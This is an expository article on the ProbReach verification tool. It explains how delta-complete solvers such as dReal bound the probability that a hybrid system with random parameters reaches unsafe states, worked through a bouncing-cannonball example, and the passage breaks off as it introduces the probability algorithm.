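# ProbReach and guaranteed reachability probabilities for hybrid systems with random parameters

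## Hybrid systems and what a delta-complete solver can answer

ProbReach is a software tool for checking the safety of machines that combine physical motion with digital control, such as insulin pumps and aircraft autopilots. Fedor Shmarov and Paolo Zuliani began building it at Newcastle University in 2014. The user supplies a mathematical model of the machine in which some quantities are random, and specifies the states the machine should avoid. ProbReach then computes the probability that the model reaches those states. Its main engine returns an interval that provably contains this probability, whereas running a simulation thousands of times would give only an estimate.

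The models are hybrid systems, which have a finite number of modes. While the system stays in one mode, its quantities change smoothly according to differential equations, which describe the mode's flow. At certain moments the system can jump to another mode, and a reset may give some quantities new values. *ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) illustrates the tool's input format with a thermostat, which is about the simplest case. The room cools in one mode until the temperature falls to 18 degrees, then the system jumps to a heating mode, where the temperature rises to 22 before the system jumps back. The reset changes nothing here because flipping the switch does not alter the room's temperature. Many models also have invariants, which are conditions that must hold for as long as the system stays in a mode. The system may leave a mode when its jump condition is met, but it has to leave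 if staying would violate the invariant.

### A cannonball that bounces once

*Probabilistic Bounded Reachability for Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Shmarov, 2018) explains the method using a cannonball that bounces when it lands. The ball leaves the ground at speed 25 and an angle of 0.7854 radians (45 degrees). The hybrid system needs only one mode, "in the air", and one jump, which leads back to the same mode and happens when the height returns to zero. The reset leaves the distance travelled unchanged and multiplies the speed by K, the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps after the bounce, which is between 0.5 and 0.9. The unsafe region is the set of states where the ball lands at a distance of 100 or more, and the question is whether the ball reaches it after one bounce.

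Write v for the launch speed, a for the angle and t for the time since the ball last left the ground. The horizontal distance grows at the rate v·cos(a), and the height changes at the rate v·sin(a) − 9.8t. The ball is therefore back on the ground at t = 2v·sin(a)/9.8, having covered a distance of 2v²·cos(a)·sin(a)/9.8. The second hop starts at speed K·v, and because the speed enters squared, it covers K² times as much. The two hops together give the landing distance:

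2v²·cos(a)·sin(a)·(K² + 1)/9.8

For the speed and angle above, this is about 63.78·(K² + 1). The ball lands in the unsafe region, at 104.59, when K = 0.8, and well short of it, at 79.72, when K = 0.5.

The equations of a quadcopter or a heart muscle cell have no such closed-form solution, and those are the models people want a tool for. The cannonball is a useful example because one can check every answer by hand.

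### Bounded reachability as a formula

Reachability asks whether any possible run of a hybrid system enters the unsafe region. Bounded reachability asks the same thing with two limits, one on the number of jumps and one on the time the system spends in each mode. With those limits in place the question fits into a single logical formula. For the cannonball, with one jump and at most 10 time units per hop, it looks like this:

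```
∃ K ∈ [0.5, 0.9]   ∃ t₀ ∈ [0, 10]   ∃ t₁ ∈ [0, 10] :
    t₀ > 0  ∧  y₀(t₀) = 0
  ∧ t₁ > 0  ∧  y₁(t₁) = 0
  ∧ x₀(t₀) + x₁(t₁) ≥ 100
```

The sign ∃ means "there exists" and ∧ means "and". The functions x₀ and y₀ give the distance and height during the first hop, and x₁ and y₁ give them during the second, which starts at speed 25K. So the formula is true if, for some K and some pair of flight times, the ball lands once and then lands again at a distance of 100 or more. The ball starts each hop on the ground, so the conditions t₀ > 0 and t₁ > 0 are needed to keep take-off from counting as a landing. Each ∃ is a bounded quantifier, which means its variable ranges over a finite interval. The values K = 0.8, t₀ ≈ 3.61 and t₁ ≈ 2.89 make the formula true.

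Larger systems need longer formulas of the same kind. The formula includes the differential equations themselves if the flow has no closed-form solution, and it uses "or" to join the sequences of modes if several lead to the unsafe region. Invariants, which the cannonball example doesn't have, add a second kind of quantifier, "for all", because they must hold at every moment between two jumps.

### Why no program can settle the exact question

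A pocket calculator is enough to answer the question for the cannonball. For hybrid systems in general, the exact question is undecidable, which means that no program can answer every instance of it correctly. Shmarov and Zuliani (2014) point out in *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems with continuous nondeterministic and probabilistic parameters* that, without a limit on the number of jumps, this holds even when every quantity changes at a constant rate.

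Limiting the jumps does not make the problem decidable, because the formula can still contain functions such as sine. Alfred Tarski showed in the 1940s that a program can decide any formula about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. No program can do this for all formulas that also use sine. The equation sin(πx) = 0 holds exactly when x is a whole number, so with sine one can write a formula that is true exactly when a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every polynomial equation.

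The sine argument doesn't cover bounded formulas, however, because it needs x to range over all the whole numbers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, give a different argument that does. For any computer program, let c be the sum of 2⁻ⁱ over every i such that the program has stopped within i steps. If the program never stops, c is exactly 0, and otherwise c is positive. Running the program for longer gives c as precisely as one likes. After 1,000 steps without a stop, c is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But a procedure that could always decide whether c = 0 could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible by Turing's halting theorem. Gao and colleagues left the question open for bounded formulas with no function more complicated than sine, though they thought undecidability plausible.

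The obstacle, then, is telling "exactly zero" from "not quite zero". A procedure that never has to draw that line has a chance.

### Delta-weakening and the two answers

The solution is to tolerate errors up to a chosen small positive number δ. Every condition is first written in the form "something > 0" or "something ≥ 0". The delta-weakening of the formula replaces each of those zeros with −δ, so an equation such as x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ. The weakened formula is easier to satisfy, so it is true whenever the original is.

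In *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) call a procedure delta-complete if it always stops and correctly returns either "unsat", meaning that the formula is false, or "delta-sat", meaning that its delta-weakening is true. If the formula is false but its delta-weakening is true, the procedure may return either answer.

Suppose someone wants to know whether the ball can reach 100 with K between 0.5 and 0.75. Using the landing distance, the formula is

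∃ K ∈ [0.5, 0.75] : 63.7755·(K² + 1) − 100 ≥ 0

The left-hand side is largest at K = 0.75, where it equals −0.351, so the formula is false and the ball falls short of 100 by about a third of a unit. With δ = 0.1, the weakened condition requires a value of at least −0.1. No K in the range meets this, so "unsat" is the only correct answer. With δ = 0.5, the condition requires at least −0.5, which K = 0.75 satisfies. "Delta-sat" is then correct as well as "unsat", although the ball still cannot reach 100.

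The main theorem of Gao and colleagues is that such a procedure exists for bounded formulas. Their proof turns the whole formula into a single number m. "And" becomes a minimum, "or" a maximum, "there exists" the maximum over the variable's range, and "for all" the minimum over it. If m is negative, the formula is false, and if m is greater than −δ, the weakening is true. The procedure computes m with an error below δ/4 and compares the result with −δ/2, so it never has to determine whether m is exactly zero. A result at or above −δ/2 means that m is greater than −3δ/4, which justifies "delta-sat". A result below −δ/2 means that m is less than −δ/4, which justifies "unsat".

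For the cannonball inequality, m is −0.351. With δ = 0.1, the computed value lies between −0.376 and −0.326, far below the threshold of −0.05, so the answer is "unsat". With δ = 0.5, it lies between −0.476 and −0.226. This range includes the threshold of −0.25, so the answer depends on the rounding error.

### Why one answer is firmer than the other

Practical solvers branch and prune instead of computing m. The solver takes a box of possible values, uses interval arithmetic to bound each expression over the box, and discards the box if the bounds rule out a solution. Otherwise, it splits the box in two and tries again. For K between 0.5 and 0.7, the landing distance lies between 79.7 and 95.1, so the solver discards that range. For K between 0.7 and 0.9, the distance lies between 95.0 and 115.5, so it keeps that range and divides it further.

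The solver returns "unsat" only after it has discarded every box. Gao and colleagues require that pruning never discard a point that satisfies the constraints, which means that if no boxes remain, there is no solution. This reasoning does not depend on δ, so "unsat" carries no numerical error even when δ is large.

An "unsat" answer is still reliable only if the solver's code is correct. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2014), in *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions*, reduce that dependence by turning the solver's steps into a logical proof, which proof-checking algorithms then validate. They used such proofs to establish many of the nonlinear inequalities in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about packing spheres.

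The solver returns "delta-sat" when it has cut a box down to a very small size and still cannot rule it out. The box may contain a real solution or only a near miss, and if it is a near miss, the answer is a false alarm. A solver can be more precise than the definition requires. On the simple inequality above, it would discard the whole range from 0.5 to 0.75 at once, whatever the value of δ. When the formula contains differential equations, the bounds are looser and near misses are harder to exclude.

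A small δ can also matter more than it seems to. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, weaken every part of the model, including the resets, so a bouncing ball may leave the ground at a speed that differs by up to δ from the correct one. For the cannonball with K = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the second hop may start at 18.85 instead of 18.75, and the ball then lands at 100.03, while the real ball lands at 99.65. So δ = 0.1 allows a false alarm in the full model, while the single inequality needed a δ of at least 0.351. The effect of δ also depends on the units. Measured in thousands, the shortfall of 0.351 becomes 0.000351, and a δ of 0.001 covers it.

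Gao and colleagues argue that engineers should want such alarms, because a system that a tiny disturbance would push into the unsafe region is hardly safe. That is a fair point for a yes-or-no safety check, provided that δ is small compared with the disturbances the machine will actually meet. It helps much less when the aim is to compute a probability, because every value of K wrongly counted as unsafe makes the result too high. A small enough δ removes a false alarm if the formula is false by some margin (the technical word is robust), but it can require far more computation. Shmarov estimates that a solver may in the worst case have to examine (1/δ)ⁿ boxes for n variables, which comes to a billion boxes for the three variables of the cannonball formula at δ = 0.001.

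### dReal and dReach

ProbReach uses the open-source solver dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke (2013) describe in *dReal* as an implementation of a delta-complete procedure for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers. Its companion dReach, presented by Kong, Gao and colleagues in *dReach*, translates a bounded reachability question about a hybrid system into such formulas and passes them to dReal.

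Typical cases run far faster than the worst-case count suggests. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, Gao and colleagues needed 14 seconds for a quadcopter model with three jumps and 135 seconds for a model of irregular heartbeat with 23 jumps. They also report that dReach did not finish in reasonable time on a system of just three polynomial differential equations, which another tool, Flow*, handled efficiently. The library that dReach used to bound the solutions of differential equations had failed on that system.

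Even a correct answer establishes only whether some value of K leads to the unsafe region. For the cannonball with K anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, a delta-complete solver has to return "delta-sat", and the alarm is genuine because K = 0.8 carries the ball past 100. But K = 0.5 does not, and the answer doesn't indicate which of the two values is likelier. Someone who has measured many bounces and knows how K varies can treat K as random and ask how probable it is that the ball lands at 100 or beyond. Shmarov and Zuliani built ProbReach to answer this question.

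## What is random in the model and what its reachability probability means

Suppose the cannonball's K is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. A ball launched at speed 25 and an angle of 45 degrees lands at 100 or beyond exactly when K is at least √0.568, which is about 0.7537. The values from 0.7537 to 0.9 cover 0.1463 of the 0.4-wide range, so the probability is 0.1463/0.4, or about 0.366.

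Measurements might show instead that K clusters around 0.7. If its density rises linearly from zero at 0.5 to a peak at 0.7 and falls linearly back to zero at 0.9, the probability drops to 0.268. The ball obeys the same equations in both cases, and the same values of K carry it past 100. The parameter values that lead to the unsafe region form what Shmarov calls the goal set. The dynamics alone determine this set, and the reachability probability is the probability that the parameter distribution assigns to it.

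### Random and nondeterministic parameters

A random parameter takes its value from a known distribution at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. Shmarov and Zuliani allow it to be a constant in the equations or a starting value, such as the launch speed. A nondeterministic parameter also keeps its value throughout, but the modeller knows only the range it lies in and does not assume that all values in that range are equally likely. Such a parameter can represent a quantity that nobody has measured or a setting that an engineer has yet to choose.

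Shmarov's random version of the cannonball model has both random and nondeterministic parameters. The launch angle is 45 degrees with probability 0.9, 60 degrees with probability 0.09 and 30 degrees with probability 0.01. The launch speed follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 3. K is nondeterministic and can take any value from 0.5 to 0.9.

To define the probability in general, let r stand for the values of the random parameters and z for those of the nondeterministic ones. The indicator function I(r, z) equals 1 if the system with these values reaches the unsafe region within the given bounds, and 0 if it does not. The reachability probability is the average of the indicator over the random parameters:

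Pr(z) = ∫ I(r, z) dP(r)

P is the probability distribution of the random parameters. For discrete parameters such as the angle, the integral is simply a weighted sum.

When K = 0.5, a ball launched at 45 degrees needs a speed of at least 28 to reach 100, which has a probability of 0.1587 under the normal distribution. At 60 or 30 degrees it needs a speed of at least about 30.09, which has a probability of 0.045. Weighting these by the probabilities of the angles gives a reachability probability of 0.9 × 0.1587 + 0.1 × 0.045, or 0.147. The same calculation for K = 0.9 gives 0.696.

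The model's reachability probability is a function of K that rises from 0.147 to 0.696. Without more information about K, a tool can at best report that range. Measuring K would narrow the range, but faster computers or a smaller δ will not.

### A probability that jumps

The reachability probability need not be a smooth function of K. Shmarov gives an example in which the launch speed is exactly 25 and only the angle is random. At 30 or 60 degrees the ball never reaches 100, though with K = 0.9 it lands at 99.97. At 45 degrees it reaches 100 if K is at least 0.7537. The reachability probability therefore jumps from 0 to 0.9 at that value of K.

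This is awkward for any method that examines a whole range of K at a time. A probability interval that is valid for all K between 0.753 and 0.754 must contain both 0 and 0.9, and narrowing the range of K does not help as long as it still includes the critical value. The interval also contains numbers, such as 0.45, that are not the probability for any K. Shmarov and Zuliani note that the possible probabilities need not fill an interval.

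The jump disappears when the launch speed is random, because a slightly larger K lowers the required speed slightly, and the normal distribution assigns little probability to a narrow band of speeds.

### Why the goal set has a probability

The integral makes sense only if the goal set has a well-defined probability, but some sets of numbers are so scattered that no consistent notion of length applies to them. The usual way to rule this out is to show that the set is Borel, meaning one can build it from intervals by taking complements and countable unions and intersections.

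The functions in a reachability formula are computable and therefore continuous, so a single condition such as f ≥ 0 defines a Borel set. "And" and "or" correspond to intersections and unions, and these also produce Borel sets. The quantifier "there exists" is harder to handle because it projects a set onto fewer dimensions, and the projection of a Borel set is not always Borel.

Shmarov and Zuliani's original proof omits this step. Shmarov's thesis includes it but makes an error, using an expression that describes the points where a condition fails for some value of a variable instead of those where it fails for every value. The conclusion still holds, at least for systems without invariants. All the variables in a bounded formula range over closed, bounded intervals, so the points that satisfy a set of "≥ 0" conditions form a closed set, and Shmarov proves elsewhere in the thesis that the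 projection of such a set is also closed. A strict condition f > 0 adds only a countable union, because it holds exactly when f ≥ 1/n for some positive whole number n. With invariants, the goal set is at worst the projection of a Borel set, and every such projection has a well-defined probability by a theorem of Nikolai Luzin.

### Zero probability does not mean impossible

When K again varies continuously, the ball lands at exactly 100 only if K = √0.568. Any single value has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so landing at exactly 100 has probability zero even though it is possible.

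Shmarov warns that the same can happen with an unsafe region. If only one value of a continuous random parameter leads there, the reachability probability is zero, but the system is not absolutely safe. The same is true for any countable set of values. This matters in practice when the assumed distribution is wrong, for example because the parameter is set by a dial that has a stop at exactly the dangerous value. If all the random parameters are discrete and each of their values has a positive probability, a reachability probability of zero does mean that the system never reaches the unsafe region.

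An "unsat" answer for the entire parameter range is therefore stronger than a reachability probability of zero, since it excludes single values as well.

### Independent parameters, drawn once

Shmarov assumes that the random parameters are independent, so the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Suppose a machine fails only when two faults occur together, and each fault has a probability of 0.1. The machine fails with probability 0.01 if the faults are independent, but 0.1 if they always share a cause. Gray, Forets and colleagues (2024), in *Verified propagation of imprecise probabilities in non-linear ODEs*, point out that analysts who lack data usually assume independence, and warn that such assumptions, when unwarranted, can lead them to seriously underestimate risks. A modeller who knows how two quantities are related can sometimes get around the restriction,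 for instance by writing two correlated normal variables as combinations of two independent ones.

A more basic limit is that each parameter takes its value only once per run. For example, a vehicle might move in 100 steps and drift sideways at each one. The drift per step is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 cm, and the vehicle leaves its lane if it ends up more than 30 cm to either side.

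If the drift comes from a misaligned wheel, it is the same at every step, so the total is 100 times a single random number. The total has a standard deviation of 100 cm, and the vehicle ends up outside the lane with a probability of 76%. If the drift comes from gusts of wind and is independent at each step, the errors largely cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then 10 cm, and the probability of ending up outside the lane is 0.27%.

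However, treating noise as a fixed bias can underestimate the risk. Suppose a single sideways movement of more than 3 cm is dangerous, perhaps because the vehicle would hit a kerb. The wheel's misalignment is drawn only once, so it causes such a movement with a probability of 0.27%. With 100 random gusts, the probability that at least one causes such a movement is about 24%.

ProbReach handles the misaligned wheel directly. Representing the gusts would take 100 random parameters, all drawn at the start and each used at its own step. Shmarov's algorithm splits a parameter box by halving every side, so the first split alone would produce 2¹⁰⁰ boxes, or about 10³⁰. This method fails if the noise changes at every instant, as in a stochastic differential equation.

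The model class also excludes jumps whose probability depends on the current state, as when a valve is more likely to stick at higher pressure. Shmarov and Zuliani left both extensions to future work. For systems with randomness in the dynamics, analysts commonly simulate many runs or approximate the system with a finite Markov model.

### Putting the randomness into the formula

Stochastic satisfiability modulo theories (stochastic SMT) addresses similar questions differently, by adding a "randomized" quantifier to the logic. This quantifier draws a variable from a distribution, so the value of a formula is a probability instead of true or false. In *Verification of Stochastic Systems by Stochastic Satisfiability Modulo Theories with Continuous Domain*, Gao and Fränzle (2015) define this value from the innermost quantifier outward. Once every variable has a value, the formula counts as 1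 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A randomized quantifier averages over its variable, and "there exists" takes the largest value that its variable can achieve (or approach).

The order of the quantifiers affects the probability. Suppose x is a free choice between 0 and 1, y is uniformly random between 0 and 1, and the condition is that they differ by at most 0.1. If x is chosen before y is drawn, the highest achievable probability is 0.2. If x is chosen afterwards, it can be set equal to y, and the probability is 1. ProbReach covers only the first case, because Pr(z) holds the nondeterministic parameters fixed while it averages over the random ones. Stochastic SMT can express both cases and can also introduce a new random variable at each step, so it can model the gusts of wind and a controller that reacts to them.

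The solver SiSAT implements stochastic SMT for discrete randomness, where each random variable has finitely many possible values. According to Shmarov, its answers come with numerical guarantees. But it cannot handle a normally distributed launch speed unless the user replaces the distribution with a finite list of speeds.

Gao and Fränzle extended the method to continuous distributions, and this work led to the tool CSiSAT. Their procedure takes a target probability and an accuracy, and returns whether the true probability is above or below the target. It may return "inconclusive" if the two differ by less than the accuracy. The procedure encloses the true probability in an interval and refines that interval only as far as needed to compare it with the target.

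In the worked example, y is uniform between 5 and 25, z is uniform between −10 and 10, and with the best choice of the remaining variable the formula holds when z ≤ y ≤ 20. Two boxes place the probability between 0.495 and 0.75, which shows that it exceeds a target of 0.45. For a target of 0.70, two boxes are not enough, but 482 boxes narrow the interval to between 0.7181 and 0.7191, which contains the exact value, 0.71875.

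Shmarov reports that CSiSAT requires continuous random parameters to have a bounded range and does not support differential equations. The second restriction is more serious for hybrid systems, because a user could enter only systems whose equations have a closed-form solution, as the cannonball's do.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Symbolic Reasoning for Nonlinear Stochastic SMT via Cylindrical Algebraic Decomposition*, use symbolic integration instead of intervals. Their method divides space into cells on which each polynomial in the formula keeps the same sign, and then integrates over the cells. For the cannonball with K uniform, it would give the exact expression (0.9 − √0.568)/0.4, where an interval method gives a narrow range around 0.366. Formulas can also contain "for all", in which case the result is the smallest probability an opponent can force. The method handles only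 polynomial conditions and densities that can be integrated symbolically in this way, which again excludes differential equations without a polynomial solution.

### When the distribution itself is uncertain

A modeller using ProbReach must give an uncertain parameter either an exact distribution or only a range. Often the modeller has a few measurements, enough to say roughly how the parameter varies but not enough to name its distribution. A probability box, or p-box, can represent this partial knowledge. It is bounded by two curves and contains every distribution whose cumulative probability (the probability of a value at or below each point) stays between them.

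Enszer and Stadtherr (2011), in *Verified Solution and Propagation of Uncertainty in Physiological Models*, propagate p-boxes for the constant parameters and starting values of a system of differential equations to its later states. They enclose the solution in a polynomial in the uncertain quantities plus a guaranteed error bound, then evaluate that polynomial with the p-boxes as inputs. For a model of a diabetic patient after a slow meal, with uncertain starting levels of glucose and insulin action, they show that the probability of a glucose level below 16 mmol/L after 50 minutes lies between 0.076 and 0.281. The calculation took about 5 seconds, while a simulation run for comparison took about 4 hours without producing guaranteed bounds.

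Part of that width is real, since the input distributions are uncertain. Another part comes from the interval arithmetic. Enszer and Stadtherr expect this second part to be significant, but the published interval does not show how much of the width it accounts for. When a quantity appears twice in an expression, interval methods allow it to take a different value each time. For x between 0 and 1, such a method bounds x − x by −1 and 1 instead of giving 0.

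A p-box for minute 50 also answers a different question, because it does not show whether the glucose level crossed a limit earlier and came back. Gray and colleagues address this by bounding the probability that the system enters a failure region at any time within a given window. Their method also allows inputs that depend on each other. The user specifies this dependence with a copula, a function that describes how variables vary together, separately from how each varies alone. Both p-box methods work with differential equations that have no jumps between modes, so neither covers the cannonball's bounce.

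## Deciding whether a whole box of parameter values reaches the unsafe region

The cannonball's probability of 0.366 came from the formula for its landing distance, which gives the goal set directly. For models without such a formula, ProbReach has to find the goal set by querying a solver. K has infinitely many possible values, so each query covers a whole range of them. With several parameters, each query covers a parameter box, made up of one range for each parameter.

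ProbReach uses two formulas because a "delta-sat" answer to a single query about a box could mean that all, some or none of the values in the box lead to the unsafe region.

### The reach formula and the miss formula

The reach formula is true if at least one value in the box leads to the unsafe region. The miss formula is true if at least one value does not. Both are true for a box that contains values of each kind. They cannot both be false, because every value either reaches the region or misses it. Shmarov combines them in a procedure called "evaluate", which works as follows:

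| Answer for the reach formula | Answer for the miss formula | Verdict on the box |
|---|---|---|
| unsat | not needed | outside the goal set |
| delta-sat | unsat | inside the goal set |
| delta-sat | delta-sat | undecided |

The solver uses the miss formula to search for a counterexample, which is a parameter value in the box that misses the unsafe region. If it proves that none exists, every value in the box reaches the region.

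Checking directly whether every value in the box reaches the region could give a wrong result, because a positive answer would be "delta-sat", which concerns only the weakened formula. For example, when K is between 0.752 and 0.7535, the ball lands between 99.84 and 99.98, short of 100. With δ = 0.5, a solver could return "delta-sat" for the direct check, and a tool that relied on this answer would count the whole box as unsafe. The miss formula is true for this box, so the solver has to return "delta-sat" for it, which keeps the box out of the goal set.

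Both verdicts thus depend only on "unsat" answers, which hold for the original formula as well as its weakening. Shmarov and Zuliani make the same point when they describe the test. A box inside the goal set reaches the exact unsafe region, and a box outside misses it. A large δ can leave more boxes undecided, but it cannot make either verdict wrong.

Shmarov applies the test to three ranges of K, with a launch speed of 25, an angle of 45 degrees and δ = 0.001. For K between 0.5 and 0.6, the ball lands between 79.7 and 86.7. Even the farthest landing is more than 13 short of the goal, so the reach formula is "unsat" and the box is outside the goal set. For K between 0.8 and 0.9, the ball lands between 104.6 and 115.4. The reach formula is "delta-sat" and the miss formula is "unsat", so the box is inside the goal set.

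For K between 0.7 and 0.8, the landing distance ranges from 95.0 to 104.6. Both formulas are true, so the solver must return "delta-sat" for both, however small δ is. The only way to make progress is to split the box. The half from 0.7 to 0.75 does not reach the unsafe region, since the ball travels at most 99.65, but the half from 0.75 to 0.8 is again undecided.

### Mixed boxes and false alarms

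The box from 0.7 to 0.8 is undecided because it is mixed, meaning that it contains values from inside and outside the goal set. A box can also remain undecided because δ is too coarse. Shmarov gives an example of this in which ProbReach keeps splitting the range of K until the undecided boxes are narrower than 0.00001. The boundary of the goal set is at K ≈ 0.7536577. With δ = 0.001, two boxes remain undecided:

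- 0.753649902 to 0.753656006
- 0.753656006 to 0.753662109

The upper box contains the boundary, so it really is mixed. The lower box lies entirely outside the goal set, but at its upper end the ball lands only about 0.00017 short of 100. This gap is smaller than δ, and the solver raised a false alarm. When Shmarov reduced δ to 0.000001, ProbReach correctly placed this box outside.

The solver did not raise every false alarm the definition permits. In the next box down, the best value of K falls short by about 0.00075, also less than 0.001, yet the solver returned "unsat". A user therefore can't predict from δ alone which boxes will stay undecided.

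The two "delta-sat" answers also don't show whether a box is mixed or a false alarm. ProbReach therefore splits the box, in case it is mixed, and reduces δ, in case it is a false alarm. If δ stayed at 0.001, the solver might never decide the values of K within about 0.00001 of the boundary, however small the boxes became. Shmarov and Zuliani (2016), in *SMT-Based Reasoning for Uncertain Hybrid Domains*, therefore set δ to a fixed fraction of the box's shortest side, so δ halves whenever that side does. They chose the fraction, 0.001, by experiment, as a compromise between false alarms and computing time.

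If all the parameters are discrete, a box may contain only one combination of values. That combination either reaches the unsafe region or does not, so an undecided verdict must be a false alarm, and the box cannot be split to resolve it. If the formula is not robust, reducing δ does not help either.

### Too many time variables

The procedure "evaluate" assumes a solver that can handle both formulas. The reach formula presents no difficulty, since it only asks whether suitable values of K and the two flight times exist. A value of K misses the unsafe region if no pair of flight times works, so the miss formula has to cover every pair:

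```
∃ K ∈ [0.8, 0.9]   ∀ t₀ ∈ [0, 10]   ∀ t₁ ∈ [0, 10] :
    not ( the ball lands at t₀,
          then lands again at t₁ at a distance of 100 or more )
```

The sign ∀ means "for all". A system that makes l jumps needs l + 1 of these time variables, one for each mode it passes through. In 2018, Shmarov knew of no publicly available solver that could handle this pattern together with differential equations. The two solvers that ProbReach supports, dReal and iSAT-ODE, could handle only one such variable in a formula of this kind, so they could check the miss formula directly only for systems that never jump.

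The 2014 version of the method had a simpler miss formula. Shmarov and Zuliani applied "for all" only to the time in the last mode and required all the earlier jumps to take place. This works if the system completes those jumps for every parameter value, but otherwise the test can give a wrong result.

Suppose K is 0.9, each hop may last at most 3.7 time units, and the box contains launch speeds from 24 to 27. Balls launched at up to about 25.64 land in time, bounce and come down beyond 100. Faster balls are still in the air when the time runs out, so they do not reach the unsafe region within the bounds. The box is therefore mixed, but the 2014 miss formula can be satisfied only by a ball that bounces and then misses. No ball in the box does this, because every ball that bounces in time goes past 100, so the test would wrongly place the whole box inside the goal set. A longer time limit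 avoids the error here, but the user has to know that one is needed.

The 2015 model format also relied on the user to write out the complement of the unsafe region by hand. If that description left out some safe states, the solver could fail to find a parameter value that misses the unsafe region, and ProbReach would again wrongly conclude that the whole box reaches it. The format in Shmarov's thesis no longer has this entry, and ProbReach generates the formulas itself.

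### One fail formula for each step

Shmarov's solution is to break "the system misses the unsafe region" into the separate steps at which it can go wrong. Each step has its own "fail" formula. There is one for every jump, plus one for the unsafe region at the end. The cannonball has two:

- **fail₀:** at every time t₀, the ball is not landing.
- **fail₁:** there is a time t₀ at which the ball lands, and at every later flight time t₁ it is not landing at 100 or beyond.

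Each contains only one "for all" over time, so existing solvers accept it. The new test checks whether any K in the box satisfies fail₀ or fail₁. If the answer is "unsat", fail₀ is false for every K in the box, so the ball always lands at some time. Since fail₁ is also false, every possible first landing leads to a second landing at 100 or beyond. The ball therefore reaches the unsafe region for every K in the box, as the verdict "inside" requires.

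The same argument works for longer sequences of jumps. At each step the system can make the next jump no matter how it arrived, and at the end it can enter the unsafe region. If several sequences of modes lead to the unsafe region, a parameter value counts as missing the region only if it fails somewhere along every sequence.

The fail formulas also correct the error in the example with launch speeds from 24 to 27. A ball launched at 26 does not land in time, so it satisfies fail₀. The solver therefore returns "delta-sat" and the box stays undecided, which is the correct result for a mixed box.

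ProbReach runs the version with fail formulas, which Shmarov calls "compute". It uses the same reach formula as "evaluate", so it is just as good at finding boxes outside the goal set. It is also correct whenever it places a box inside, but it can leave undecided some boxes that "evaluate" would place inside.

### Jumps that can happen at several times

The loss comes from the words "every possible first landing". A system can reach the unsafe region through a single run, but the fail formulas hold only if every way of making a jump leads on to the next step.

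Shmarov shows the difference by removing the condition t > 0 from the cannonball's jump. The ball can then bounce whenever its height is zero, including at launch. If K = 0.8 and the ball bounces at launch, its speed drops from 25 to 20 and it lands at only 40.8. It can still reach 104.6 by bouncing at the normal time, so K = 0.8 belongs to the goal set. But the early bounce satisfies fail₁, and "compute" returns "undecided" for K between 0.8 and 0.9, where "evaluate" would return "inside".

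Neither a smaller δ nor more splitting can solve this problem, because the early bounce is possible for every K. If K were uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 0.9, ProbReach could never place any box inside the goal set, so the lower end of its probability interval would stay at 0 although the true probability is 0.366. The interval would still be correct but useless as evidence that the ball is likely to go too far.

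The problem disappears if all jumps are deterministic. Shmarov calls a jump deterministic if, for any starting state and parameter values, the system can make it at no more than one moment while in the mode. The original cannonball is an example. Its height returns to zero only once after take-off, so "some landing" and "every landing" mean the same thing. Shmarov proves that when all jumps are deterministic, the fail formulas together are equivalent to the original miss formula. He concludes that "compute" and "evaluate" return the same verdicts, but equivalence doesn't guarantee this, because the solver could still raise a false alarm on one version and not the other.

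Whether a jump is deterministic can depend on how the modeller writes it. In Shmarov and Zuliani's thermostat model, the system may leave the cooling mode when the temperature is at most 18, and an invariant requires it to be at least 18, so the jump can happen only at exactly 18. The fail formulas, however, are written for systems without invariants. Shmarov notes that one can check invariants separately by showing that the system does not reach a state that violates them, which requires up to l additional formulas. If the modeller only drops the invariant, the thermostat can switch at any time after the temperature falls to 18, and the jump is no longer deterministic. Changing the jump condition to "exactly 18" makes the jump deterministic again.

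The drawback of exact conditions is that there may be no δ that guarantees ProbReach will recognize a box inside the goal set. The cannonball's fail formulas contain the condition "height ≠ 0", which means "height > 0 or height < 0". Its delta-weakening is "height > −δ or height < δ", which every number satisfies. The weakened formulas are therefore true for every δ, even when K is far inside the goal set, so a delta-complete solver may always return "delta-sat" for the fail formulas. Shmarov nevertheless reports that ProbReach does place cannonball boxes inside the goal set.

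### The cost of one verdict

Deciding even a single box can take a great deal of computation. According to Gao and colleagues, the delta-decision problem is PSPACE-complete for formulas with Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, whose rates change at a limited speed as the state changes. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with input size, although the running time may grow exponentially. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

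The miss formula combines "there exists" with "for all", which can put it in a higher complexity class than the reach formula when the system has no differential equations. Shmarov and Zuliani show that with Lipschitz-continuous differential equations, even their whole probability algorithm is PSPACE-complete. The differential equations are already so hard that the extra quantifiers don't raise the complexity class.

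The running time in practice depends more on the number of variables. A call to the solver involves one variable for each parameter that varies within the box and one for the time in each mode. Shmarov's worst-case estimate is (1/δ)ⁿ boxes for n variables, so one more jump, which adds a time variable, multiplies the estimate by 1,000 at δ = 0.001. Reducing δ along with the parameter box also increases the estimate. With three variables, halving δ increases it eightfold. But Shmarov observes that solvers often work faster on smaller parameter boxes, so splitting a box before querying the solver can save time if it does not create too many boxes.

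The number of solver calls per box matters less, because it grows only in proportion to the number of jumps. With dReal, ProbReach generates the fail formulas one at a time, as the solver needs them. Shmarov found that iSAT-ODE was sometimes faster on satisfiable formulas, while dReal was faster on unsatisfiable ones.

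## From decided boxes to an interval around the probability

To calculate the probability of reaching the unsafe region, ProbReach's formal engine adds up the full probability of each box that lies inside the goal set and counts nothing for boxes outside it. It keeps splitting the undecided boxes until little probability is left in them.

For a model whose parameters are all random, the algorithm in Shmarov's thesis works as follows:

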